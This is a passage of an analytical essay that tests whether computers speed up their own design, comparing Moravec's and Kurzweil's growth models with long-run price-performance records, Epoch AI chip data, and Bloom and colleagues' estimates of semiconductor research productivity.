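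In the discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify in theory that knowledge grows at a rate more than proportional to its size, except by a logarithmic factor. He also doubted that knowledge could become infinite, since matter and energy appear to be finite. This second reason concerns only the point where the equation stops applying, so it does not favour a double exponential over a hyperbola before then.

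Sandberg describes a similar choice in economics. If knowledge grows in proportion to some power of itself, a power above 1 gives infinite knowledge at a future date, and a power below 1 implies that there was no knowledge before some past date. Economists who find both results implausible assume the power is exactly 1. The computer-aided model also needs a power of exactly 1, or very close to it, over many doublings to give a constant doubling time. The implausibility of the alternatives does not explain why the power would stay near 1.

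### Constant design time

One possible explanation is that computers become harder to design as fast as they become more powerful. *The Curve of Capability* proposes this in a single sentence: to design a generation of computers in a given time takes twice the computing power that the previous generation took. The post does not give equations, but we can derive the result in two lines. Let V be the power of the present generation, C the amount of computation needed to design the next one, and T the time this takes:

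T = C/V

C = aV, so T = a.

The constant a is the design time. If each generation is twice as powerful as the last, computing power doubles every a years indefinitely. This is the case r = 2 in the discrete argument about artificial researchers, where the extra speed is just enough to do the extra work.

It is also Kurzweil's plain exponential in another form. Suppose that accumulated knowledge, W, is the total computation spent on design so far. If V starts at 1 and doubles each generation, the successive generations have taken a, 2a, 4a and so on, which adds up to roughly a times the power of the newest machine. This sum gives a reason for computing power to be proportional to accumulated knowledge, as in V = c₁W.

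A former Intel employee supported the idea in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. All else being equal, he expected design cycles to shorten nearly in proportion to computing power, so engineers with computers from ten years in the future would finish a cycle hundreds of times faster. This fitted his experience that cycles had stayed about the same length, because designing chips that were hundreds of times more complex and much faster had used up the additional computing power.

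Baumgartner (2008), in *Moore's Law v. Verification Complexity*, described the same race from inside IBM. Verification means checking that a design will compute correctly. As the number of components doubles about every two years, verification appears to become exponentially harder, and engineers have to use existing computers to check the designs of future ones.

But the required computation does not have to grow in exact proportion to V. If it grows as V^q, where q is a constant, the design time is proportional to V^(q−1). By our calculation, the design time halves after ten doublings of V if q is 0.9 and doubles if q is 1.1. The first case is Moravec's equation with n = 10. A steady doubling time over dozens of doublings therefore requires q to be within a few hundredths of 1.

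Baumgartner's examples do not point to a single value. IBM's POWER4 processor had two cores and the POWER7 had eight, but copying a core does not make the core itself harder to verify, though the interactions between cores may become harder to check. At the other extreme, doubling the width of the numbers made arithmetic infeasible to verify with the engineers' method. They could split the verification of 64-bit multiplication and addition into about 585 cases, and the method could handle all of them. For 128-bit numbers there were about 1,244 cases, and the method could practically handle none of them.

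Better methods can also reduce the computation a task requires. A reader of *The Curve of Capability* gave the example of RSA-129, a large number published as a factoring challenge. Mathematicians factored it far sooner than early estimates had suggested, even those that allowed for faster computers, because they had found better algorithms.

Engineers can, however, adjust how much computation a design requires to the computing power they have. The former Intel employee thought that with hundreds of times less computing power, the company would have made much more conservative designs, with wider margins against timing errors, and that with hundreds of times more, it would have tried more radical ones. This could keep q near 1 in practice, but it also reverses the explanation. If a company sets a schedule first and then attempts whatever design its computers can handle in that time, the schedule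 keeps design time constant.

Design is also only part of the work. The former employee pointed out that the manufacturing process limits the number of transistors on a chip, and that much of the physical experimentation behind a new process would not go any faster with better computers. We can add a fixed time b for experiments and human thought:

T = C/V + b = a + b.

The time per generation is still constant, whatever share of it is due to computing. When a is zero, the same formula describes the humanity model with a constant workforce. A steady doubling time therefore does not favor the computer-aided model over the humanity model, even if the constant-design-time argument is correct.

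To help separate the two views, Yudkowsky asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* how much Intel would slow down if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed computers from 2018. He thought a very large effect would make it plausible that Moore's Law was exponential mainly because of this feedback, while a small effect would require another explanation. One possible explanation he offered was that customers respond to the logarithm of computing power, so Intel spends only what it needs to achieve a certain multiple. He expected the effect to be modest, because Intel could make up for old computers by buying more of them. The former employee replied that little of the software would run well on large numbers of processors.

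However, the two halves of the experiment can give very different answers. Suppose computing accounts for a tenth of the time per generation, and ten years of progress make computers a hundred times faster. By our calculation, engineers doing the same work on the old computers would take about eleven times as long, while engineers with the future computers would save just under 10% of their time. Computing power could thus be indispensable to the present pace even if more of it would not raise that pace much. The computer-aided model implies both that slower computers would slow progress and that faster ones would speed it up, so evidence that chip designers could not manage without modern computers supports only half of it.

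### Assumptions and predicted doubling times

The table lists the versions in which computers do the research. Kurzweil leaves the fixed resources in his first version implicit, and we calculated the doubling times from the equations.

| Version | Assumptions | Computing power over time | Predicted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, computers only | V = exp(W); dW/dt = V | Hyperbola with a singularity | Halves with every doubling |
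| Moravec, 2003 | dV/dt = V^((n+1)/n) | Faster than exponential, with a singularity at t = n | Halves after every n doublings |
| Kurzweil, fixed resources | V = c₁W; dW/dt = c₂V | Exponential | Fixed at ln 2 / (c₁c₂) |
| Kurzweil, growing resources | As above, with dW/dt = c₂NV and N growing exponentially | Double exponential | Halves every ln 2 / c₄ years |
| Kurzweil, network effect | V = c₁W; dW/dt = W + W ln W | Double exponential | Shrinks as 1/(1 + ln W) |
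| Sandberg's objection | As for growing resources, but N rises with W | Faster than exponential, with a singularity | Shrinks with every doubling |
| Constant design time | Computation needed for each design is proportional to V | Exponential | Fixed at the design time, if each generation doubles V |

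## What the record of computer performance shows

If computers set the pace of research, the doubling time should have shortened as computing power, V, increased. Several researchers have compiled records long enough to test this. They give growth rates in natural logarithms, base-10 logarithms or yearly percentages, which are easy to confuse. A rate of 20% a year means a doubling every 3.5 years in natural logarithms but every 1.5 years in base-10 logarithms. The doubling times in this section are our own conversions unless we attribute them to a source.

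### From hand calculation to the personal computer

The longest economic record is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus. It compares 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Nordhaus rated the earliest machines by how fast they could add, those from the Second World War to about 1975 by a formula that includes memory and input speed, and later ones by benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs. His costs include both buying and running the machine.

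Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the drop came after 1944. Nordhaus placed a break in the trend at that year, although the neighbouring years fit nearly as well. The table shows his fitted rates.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (natural logarithms) | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | About 115 years |
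| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The growth rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the war, the doubling time lengthened for three decades, fell sharply and then lengthened a little. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period. The later figures depend on the choice of benchmark. From 1992 to 2002, his measure of performance per dollar grew by 62% a year (a doubling time of 1.1 years), but a set of tests published by the magazine PC World showed 52% (1.3 years).

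The change from gears and relays to vacuum tubes is a more natural explanation for the break at 1944 than computer-aided research, even though electronic computers appeared at that time. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the improvement over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold, an average of 2.3% a year. Growth then jumped to 45% a year, about twenty times the earlier rate. If a tenfold improvement in computers had caused that jump, the next tenfold improvement should have caused another. But the cost of computing fell about 90-fold between 1945 and 1955, then fell slightly more slowly over the following decade.

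### A smooth curve or a series of breaks

Kurzweil drew a smooth curve through much the same history. His fitted double exponential for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

S is 10^−5 in 1900 and 10^9.4 in 2000. Between 1900 and 1940, price-performance improves about 6,000-fold on the curve but only by about a quarter on Nordhaus's fitted trend. Nordhaus includes operating costs, which may explain part of the difference, because an adding machine needs a clerk to work it. But even the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person calculating by hand, so a 6,000-fold gain is unlikely.

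Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for a shrinking doubling time more formally. They used six series, covering data storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. From each they kept only the record-breakers, the machines that outperformed everything before them, and then they fitted a family of curves. In our notation the family is

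dV/dt = kV^(1+b).

For positive b, this is the hyperbolic growth of Moravec's 2003 equation, with b = 1/n, and for b = 0 it is exponential growth. (Their shape parameter, λ, is −b.) The fitted b was positive and statistically significant in all six series, so a constant doubling time does not fit any of them.

They could not establish which kind of curve does fit, because the differences in score were too small. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, even after a penalty for the extra constants. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The fitted curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards, and the estimated dates of the singularities were too uncertain to be of much use.

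*Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's blog post, takes the opposite view that computing follows a pure exponential, undisturbed by wars and depressions. It argues that each technology follows its own S-shaped curve, with slow growth at both ends, and that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. That is a reasonable description of a chart covering many powers of ten. But the models differ in slope, and a moderate change in slope is hard to see on such a chart.

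A hyperbola can also arise without computers helping with research. Nagy and colleagues also derived their family of curves from a model in which computers play no special part. In that model, an innovation is finished only when the last of its many requirements is finished. Progress can be slower than exponential, exponential or faster, depending on how the finishing times are distributed.

### Slower processors and faster AI chips since 2000

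Nagy and colleagues took their data from a collection published in 2006, before the most important change in the recent record, a slowdown in price-performance gains. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using the prices and benchmark scores of central processors, the general-purpose chips in most computers. Averaged over four benchmarks, the doubling time of price-performance was 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and 21 years from 2015 to 2022. Much of the last figure is due to one benchmark, on which computing became more expensive after 2015. On the two benchmarks that measure how many tasks a machine can complete in a given time, the doubling time after 2015 was six to seven years.

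Their abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their estimates for central processors also show a large slowdown after 2005. They chose 2005 as a dividing line because of the end of Dennard scaling. Under this rule, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on its number of transistors, so manufacturers could double the number of transistors without making the chip hotter. After the rule failed, in about 2004, clock speeds stalled.

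Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, note that Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to project clock speeds that turned out far too high. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when they wrote, because manufacturers had begun putting several processors on one chip. Growth in memory chip capacity per dollar had already slowed.

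Graphics processors, or GPUs, improved faster. They perform many simple operations at once, which suits video games and AI. Coyle and Hampton found a doubling time of 2.1 years for GPUs from 2006 to 2015 and 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* fits a single trend to 470 GPUs and gets 2.46 years, or 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

The newest measurements cover the chips that AI companies buy. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* combines the prices and specifications of 24 AI chips with estimates of how many of each were sold. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

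Twelve quarters are too few to show whether the doubling time is changing. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. The average doubling time is similar over a longer period. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

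Whether progress has slowed since 2015 depends partly on the kind of arithmetic measured. Coyle and Hampton's GPU figures are for 32-bit numbers. AI can use shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster, and manufacturers have added circuits called tensor cores for the matrix multiplications that AI needs. Epoch AI's *Peak performance hardware on different precisions* gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for chip performance in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, excluding the further gains from tensor cores and specialised number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) says its 32-bit figures may understate real performance for the same reason. Even the shortest of these doubling times is longer than the one Nordhaus found for 1985 to 2006.

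### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of a human brain takes 10^16 calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. His fitted curve gives 10^16.03 for that year.

Epoch AI's figures allow a check. In the first quarter of 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second. A bit-operation count is the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so dividing by 16 gives the number of 16-bit operations. For $1,000 this is

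5.6 × 10^11 × 1,000 / 16 = 3.5 × 10^13 operations per second,

or about 290 times less than the forecast. Counting 8-bit operations instead halves the shortfall to a factor of about 140. Put another way, Nvidia's H100, the chip that took the most spending that year, would have met the forecast in 16-bit arithmetic at a price of about $100. Epoch AI puts its actual price in 2023 at $30,000.

The forecast was further off for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, which is closer to what a calculation meant on older computers. The H200, released in November 2024, performs 6.7 × 10^13 such operations per second. At $28,000, the price Epoch AI uses for the H100 and H200 in that year, $1,000 buys 2.4 × 10^12 operations per second, about 1/4,000 of the forecast.

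Kurzweil's forecast is still too high when cheaper hardware is considered. Gaming graphics cards offer more operations per dollar than data-centre chips, which would narrow the gap, but not by a factor of hundreds. Kurzweil's thousand dollars were also worth more in 2005, but adjusting for inflation changes the result by less than a factor of two.

Kurzweil's curve contains about 22 doublings from 2000 to 2023, while the 16-bit result is about 14 doublings above his figure for 2000. On his curve, the doubling time falls to 11 months by 2023. If the actual doubling time stays at its present 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 16-bit operations per second in about 2037, the year in which Kurzweil expected one cent to buy them.

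### Growth in proportion to computing power

In the simplest computer-aided model, dV/dt = kV², a doubling time of two years leads to a singularity after 2/ln 2, or 2.9 years.

Nordhaus's post-war record is enough to reject this. With the doubling time of 1.5 years that he found for 1945 to 1955, V should have become infinite within 2.2 years. Instead, it doubled about 41 times between 1945 and 2006. The equation requires the doubling time to halve with each doubling, but it fell only from 1.5 years to 1.1. Errors in the recorded price or speed of a few machines could not explain so large a difference.

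### How weak would the feedback have to be?

A weaker version makes the growth rate, g, proportional to V^b, where b is small. This is the family of curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted. Two measurements of the growth rate, together with the rise in V between them, are enough to estimate b:

b = log(g₂/g₁) / log(V₂/V₁).

On Kurzweil's curve, V rises by a factor of 10^14.4 between 1900 and 2000, while the growth rate rises 3.4-fold, from 17% to 57% a year in natural logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of 3.4 is 0.531, so

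b = 0.531 / 14.4 = 0.037.

At b = 0.037, V has to double about 27 times before the doubling time halves. The time left before the singularity is 1/(bg). In 2000, g was 0.575, so the time left was 1/(0.037 × 0.575), or 47 years, which puts the singularity in 2047.

The date depends on which year we start from. Starting from the growth rate in 1900 with the same b gives 2060, because Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, not a hyperbola. If we instead match a hyperbola to his curve at a single date, so that the two agree on both the growth rate and how fast it is rising, the singularity always falls 82 years after that date. The predicted date keeps moving later because Kurzweil's curve has no singularity.

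Nordhaus's data give an estimate that does not depend on prewar machines. In his data, price-performance grew by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. Between the midpoints of those periods, V rose by a factor of 10^6.4, and b again comes to 0.037. The agreement is partly luck, since comparing only 1945–55 with 1995–2006 gives 0.013, and starting from the slow decade of 1975–85 gives 0.09.

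Epoch AI measured growth of 49% a year, or 40% in natural logarithms. Around mid-2024, the middle of the period its measurements cover, $1,000 bought about 5.5 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second.

| Comparison | Growth rate at start and end | Rise in V | b | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve, 1900 and 2000 | 17%, 57% | 10^14.4 | 0.037 | 2047 |
| Nordhaus, 1945–80 and 1980–2006 | 37%, 64% | 10^6.4 | 0.037 | 2035 |
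| Kurzweil's curve in 1900, Epoch AI in 2023–25 | 17%, 40% | 10^18.7 | 0.020 | About 2150 |
| Kurzweil's curve in 2000, Epoch AI in 2023–25 | 57%, 40% | 10^4.3 | −0.037 | None |

Adding two more decades of data cuts the long-run estimate almost in half and moves the projected singularity a century later. Epoch AI's confidence interval for recent growth corresponds to b between 0.014 and 0.025 and a singularity between about 2100 and 2260. Joining two records that measure different machines is crude, but a tenfold error in V in 2024 would change b by only 0.001.

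The last row, which covers the period since 2000, matters more. Computing power has risen about 20,000-fold over that period, but its growth rate has fallen, so b is negative. The growth rate has fallen much more steeply for central processors alone. A weak feedback could still have operated throughout, but something else must have more than offset it.

### Objections to these tests

Chip designers can buy more computers as well as better ones, so the growth rate may depend on the total computing power available to researchers rather than on price-performance.

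In the United States, the two have moved together fairly closely. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) estimates the country's total stock of computing power from official investment figures, allowing for old machines going out of use. It attributes the stock's growth almost entirely to the falling price of computing, since investment grew much more slowly.

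When total computing capacity and price-performance have grown at different rates, total capacity has usually grown faster. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers made 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, while the cost of a calculation hardly fell. More recently, the AI computing capacity sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, while price-performance has been doubling every 1.7 years.

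This further weakens the case for the computer-aided model. The model predicts that the doubling time shrinks more when computing power grows more, but the observed acceleration is still the same small one. For example, if spending on computers had grown a thousandfold during the twentieth century, total computing would have risen by a factor of 10^17.4, and the estimate of b would fall from 0.037 to 0.031. The objection would help the model only if the computing power available to chip designers had grown much more slowly than the total.

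Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. This surge is a less decisive case because engineers had designed many of those chips before most of the new capacity existed, so any effect on research might not show until later generations of chips.

Nordhaus and a colleague found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates of the same early machine's speed could differ by a factor of three. Plotting errors can be larger. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the vertical axis of a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 paper seems to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. Mislabelling the axis this way would not change the slope of the trend, which is all that affects the doubling time.

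Selection is harder to correct for. The people who compile these records know how performance later changed, and they can choose which machines to include and where to divide the series. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that the choice of segments can support almost any conclusion. In response, they used a statistical procedure to place the break, but their series still contains only record-breaking machines, and a missing early record changes the curve.

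A threefold error in the speed of a machine from 1900 would barely change b, because V rises by more than fourteen powers of ten. An error in the growth rate at that time matters far more. If Nordhaus is right that prices hardly moved before the war, the century contains one large jump rather than the smooth acceleration of Kurzweil's curve. The early data are therefore poor evidence for a positive b. The strict model fails regardless of the early data, because the post-war machines are enough to rule it out.

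The third objection is that better computers might be speeding up chip design, but physical limits may be hiding this feedback by making the design problems harder. Transistors are now so small that Brooks compares shrinking them further to halving a pile of sand that has only one grain left.

Suppose that better computers multiply the growth rate by V^p, while increasing difficulty divides it by V^q. The observed b is then p − q. A value near zero could mean that both effects are weak, or that both are strong and nearly cancel. Performance data cannot distinguish between these two cases. The constant-design-time argument is an example of the second, since it holds that designs need more computation as fast as computers can supply it.

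The end of Dennard scaling explains why the doubling time for central processors lengthened after 2004, but not why four decades of better computers before 1985 produced no lasting acceleration. For those decades, the objection holds only if difficulty rose more gradually, keeping pace with V from the first vacuum-tube machines onwards. The number of researchers was also rising, which should have shortened the doubling time even without help from computers. If difficulty did rise that much, each researcher should have achieved less over time.

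## What population and researcher numbers show

To find out whether each researcher has achieved less over time, we need to know how many people were doing the research. The broadest count is the whole world population. If Kremer's equation applies to hardware, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to that population. The world had about 1.65 billion people in 1900, 2.5 billion in 1950, 3.7 billion in 1970 and 6.1 billion in 2000. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) gives 8.2 billion for 2024.

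### A close match for the twentieth century

Population grew 3.7-fold between 1900 and 2000, while the growth rate on Kurzweil's fitted curve rose 3.4-fold, from 17% to 57% a year. This seems to support the humanity model, which also agrees fairly well with the curve in between. The table's prediction starts from Kurzweil's doubling time in 1900 and shortens it in proportion as population grows. The last column gives price-performance doubling times from Nordhaus's data and, for 2024, from Epoch AI's.

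| Year | World population | Doubling time predicted from population (our calculation) | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.65 billion | 4.1 years (starting value) | 4.1 years | About 115 years (before 1945) |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years (1945–55) |
| 1970 | 3.7 billion | 1.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years (1965–75) |
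| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.2 years (1975–85) |
| 2000 | 6.1 billion | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.1 years (1995–2006) |
| 2024 | 8.2 billion | 10 months | 11 months | 1.7 years (2023–25) |

The match with Kurzweil's curve is weak evidence, because many things grew three- or fourfold during the twentieth century and any of them would have fitted about as well. A weak enough feedback from computing power itself also fits. The measured doubling times agree with the prediction only in the rows around 1970 and 2000.

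The prediction fails most clearly for the period before electronic computers. Population was about 0.9 billion in 1800, which would give a doubling time of 7.5 years. By our calculation, computing should then have improved about 300,000-fold during the nineteenth century, but even the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. With the 170 million people Kremer estimates for the year 1, computing power would have doubled every 40 years, or 25 times in the next thousand years, but people still calculated by hand or on an abacus throughout that period.

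Nobody in the year 1 was trying to build a computer, and the earlier inventions it depends on did not exist. The relevant figure is therefore the number of people working on computers, and world population is a poor guide to it.

The prediction also fails after the war. Between 1950 and 1980 population grew by nearly 80%, while the growth rate of price-performance fell by half. Since 1970 population has more than doubled, which should have cut the doubling time from 1.9 years to about ten months. The actual doubling time is 1.7 years for AI chips and several times longer for central processors.

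Even if the equation were right, population growth could not speed up hardware progress much more. The United Nations expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, about a quarter more than in 2024. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 1.7 years to about 1.4.

### Counting the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research behind the growth in chip density, their term for the number of transistors on a processor. Charles Jones had objected to Kremer's equation in the 1990s.

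They started with the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get research effort, the number of researchers the money could have hired. For example, if spending rises tenfold while average income rises fivefold, research effort doubles.

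Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues defined research productivity as this growth rate divided by research effort. Since the growth rate was constant, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. They kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

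The team assumed a steady 35% growth rate because transistor counts follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. They did not measure the rate year by year, and they point out that any slowdown in Moore's Law would make the fall in research productivity larger.

Counting only researchers instead of the whole population makes the problem worse. World population roughly doubled between 1971 and 2014, so by Kremer's equation the doubling time should have halved. If the growth rate were proportional to research effort, as in Solomonoff's equations, a doubling time of two years would have fallen to about six weeks.

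By our calculation, population growth explains only a factor of about two in the 18-fold rise. The remaining factor of nine came from devoting a larger share of the world's resources to chip research. That share cannot rise forever, so if population stops growing, research effort will eventually stop growing too, unless machines supply more of it.

### An equation in which progress gets harder

The humanity model can still fit these figures if each improvement makes the next one harder. Let E be research effort and V computing power, measured here by chip density. Then

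growth rate of V = cE^a / V^d.

The constant c sets the scale. The exponent a describes how strongly the growth rate responds to additional effort. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at any given moment. The exponent d describes how quickly progress gets harder as V rises, and a value of zero means it doesn't get harder.

With a = 1, this is the equation Jones proposed for technology in general, A′ = BLA^φ, where d = 1 − φ. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but a fixed number of researchers cannot keep the growth rate constant. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, still treats hardware research this way. Its users can also set a limit on hardware efficiency, which the equation above does not include.

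To estimate d, suppose that V grows at a constant rate. Then the right-hand side of the equation must also be constant, so E^a and V^d must grow at the same rate:

a × (growth rate of E) = d × (growth rate of V).

With a = 1 and the figures from Bloom and colleagues,

d = 0.068 / 0.35 = 0.19.

They round this to 0.2. Since 2^0.19 is 1.14, each doubling of chip density takes about 14% more effort than the one before to happen in the same two years. The effort needed doubles after about five doublings of density (1/0.19). Over the 21 or 22 density doublings between 1971 and 2014, it rose 18-fold.

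This rate of increase is mild compared with other fields. For the American economy as a whole, the team estimates d at 3.4, so each doubling of research effort supports only about 0.3 doublings of productivity. Their estimates for corn are 4.5 and 7.2. Research productivity has fallen quickly in semiconductors mainly because research effort, and with it chip density, has grown so fast.

As in Jones's equation, the long-run doubling time depends on how fast effort grows. If effort grew at 3.4% a year instead of 6.8%, the doubling time would eventually lengthen from two years to four.

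If effort stopped growing altogether, V^d would increase by the same amount every year. By our calculation, the doubling time would then be

2 × (1 + 0.068t) years,

where t is the number of years since effort stopped growing. It would reach four years after about 15 years and keep lengthening. Progress would never stop, but it would no longer be exponential.

If research effort doubled only once and then grew at its old rate, the doubling time would at first fall to one year. The faster improvement in chips would make further progress harder, so the doubling time would drift back towards two years. Chips would end up with about 35 times as many transistors as they would otherwise have had.

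These figures also bear on the disagreement between Moravec and Kurzweil about what an addition to knowledge is worth. Suppose that knowledge, W, is the total research effort so far. Moravec's V = exp(W) corresponds to d = 0, and Kurzweil's V = c₁W to d = 1. An estimate of 0.19 lies between them, and solving the equation gives V proportional to about the fifth power of W. (This comparison is ours, and it uses chip density where both men meant computing power more broadly.)

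### What the estimate implies about help from computers

Research spending includes engineers' computers, but dividing it by wages counts each computer only as the number of researchers its price could have hired. If computers become a thousand times faster at the same price, measured effort does not change.

The value of d therefore includes any benefit from faster computers. It equals q − p, where q is the earlier exponent for increasing difficulty and p is the one for help from computers. If d is 0.19, computers could contribute nothing (p = 0, q = 0.19) or they could contribute substantially (p = 0.3, q = 0.49), and we cannot determine which from the number of researchers.

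But it weakens the evidence for a net acceleration. The small positive feedback in the long-run price-performance records, with b between about 0.02 and 0.04, came from attributing all of the acceleration to computing power. After allowing for research effort, the corresponding value for chip density is −0.19. The two estimates use different measures and periods, so the size of the difference means little. But research effort grew more than enough to explain a slight acceleration without any help from computers.

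### Whose effort counts

The value of d depends on who counts as a researcher. We calculated the last two columns of this table from growth of 35% a year and a = 1. The third to sixth rows use different versions of the team's estimate.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | d | Doublings of chip density per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population since 1970 | 1.5% | 0.04 | 23 |
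| All American research since the 1930s | 4.3% | 0.12 | 8.1 |
| Semiconductor research, with every firm weighted by its patents | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Broad estimate, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at reduced weight | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

Intel's row is the least informative because the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Its later growth mostly shows a small company becoming a large one.

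The first row shows that even world population can fit a steady doubling time if d is small enough, so we can't tell from the equation alone whose work matters. The jump in the growth rate around 1945 is evidence against population as the driver, because a gradual rise in population could not explain it. More people working on electronics could explain the jump, and so could the new technology itself.

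People outside the chip industry still contribute. A discovery in another branch of materials science may improve chips without appearing in any chip company's accounts. Bloom and colleagues point out that such discoveries would raise measured research productivity, so they cannot explain its fall. But they also affect the doubling time, and the measured effort leaves them out. If these contributions have grown, output per person has fallen even more than the measured effort suggests.

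Errors in the early data could work the other way. If the accounts leave out many firms from the 1970s, research effort started higher and rose less than estimated. The team tried to reduce this risk by including firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* how a few assumptions could eliminate the 18-fold rise. First, they count only the research that patents identify as semiconductor research, which reduces the factor to 8 (third row of the table). This matters because semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010. Next, they suppose that half of the remaining research in 2014 concerned solar cells, sensors and other products unrelated to chip density, which reduces the factor to 4.

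They then suppose that software companies have attracted many of the most talented engineers. If the typical chip researcher has fallen from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, they estimate that each researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before, based on studies that followed mathematically gifted young people for decades. Effective effort would then not have grown. Finally, if older and more bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to develop an idea, effective effort would have halved.

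The critics themselves consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant, and offer the calculation only to show how uncertain the estimate is. In a September 2021 reply, the original team asked whether anyone really believed that the number of researchers working on Moore's Law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. The question appeals to common sense rather than data, but it is a fair reply to assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction.

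The first two adjustments concern which research to count, and they are reasonable. Even a factor of 4 gives a d of 0.09 by our calculation, which means that effort doubles once for every 11 doublings of density. The other two explain why researchers might achieve less, but they don't reduce the number of people firms employ. In the short run, a forecast based on actual research spending is the same whether ideas are harder to find or researchers are less able. The cause matters in the long run, because a firm can reorganise its research but cannot discover the same idea twice.

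### Spending and headcount

Measuring research effort by spending instead of headcount helps adjust for differences in talent. If firms hire the best researchers first and then less able ones at lower pay, the later hires add less to spending and so count for less. Bloom and colleagues rely on this adjustment.

The adjustment works only if pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues doubt that it does, and give the example of Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers. In 1976 he earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average man with a four-year degree. If a firm had replaced him with an ordinary engineer, its spending and measured effort would barely have changed.

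In a study of AI research, Douglas and Verstyuk measured labour by the number of people in relevant occupations and found that real wages in those occupations had kept a constant premium over the general wage since 1970. When the premium is constant, salary spending divided by the general wage rises in proportion to headcount. This evidence is indirect, because the occupations are not those of chip engineers, and a constant premium does not prove that ability stayed constant. But the finding makes it less likely that the choice between spending and headcount could by itself produce an 18-fold rise.

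Dividing research spending by the American graduate wage is another source of error, since many of the firms are in Asia or Europe. The same money hires more engineers where wages are lower than in the United States. If research has moved towards such countries, effort has risen by more than the estimate, which would offset some of the critics' corrections. The team got similar results when it divided by GDP per person instead.

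The value of a is also uncertain, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If a is 0.75, the team estimates that research productivity falls by 5.1% a year rather than 6.8%, and d drops to 0.15. But the data determine only the ratio of a to d. Whatever the value of a, each doubling of research effort has gone with about five doublings of chip density.

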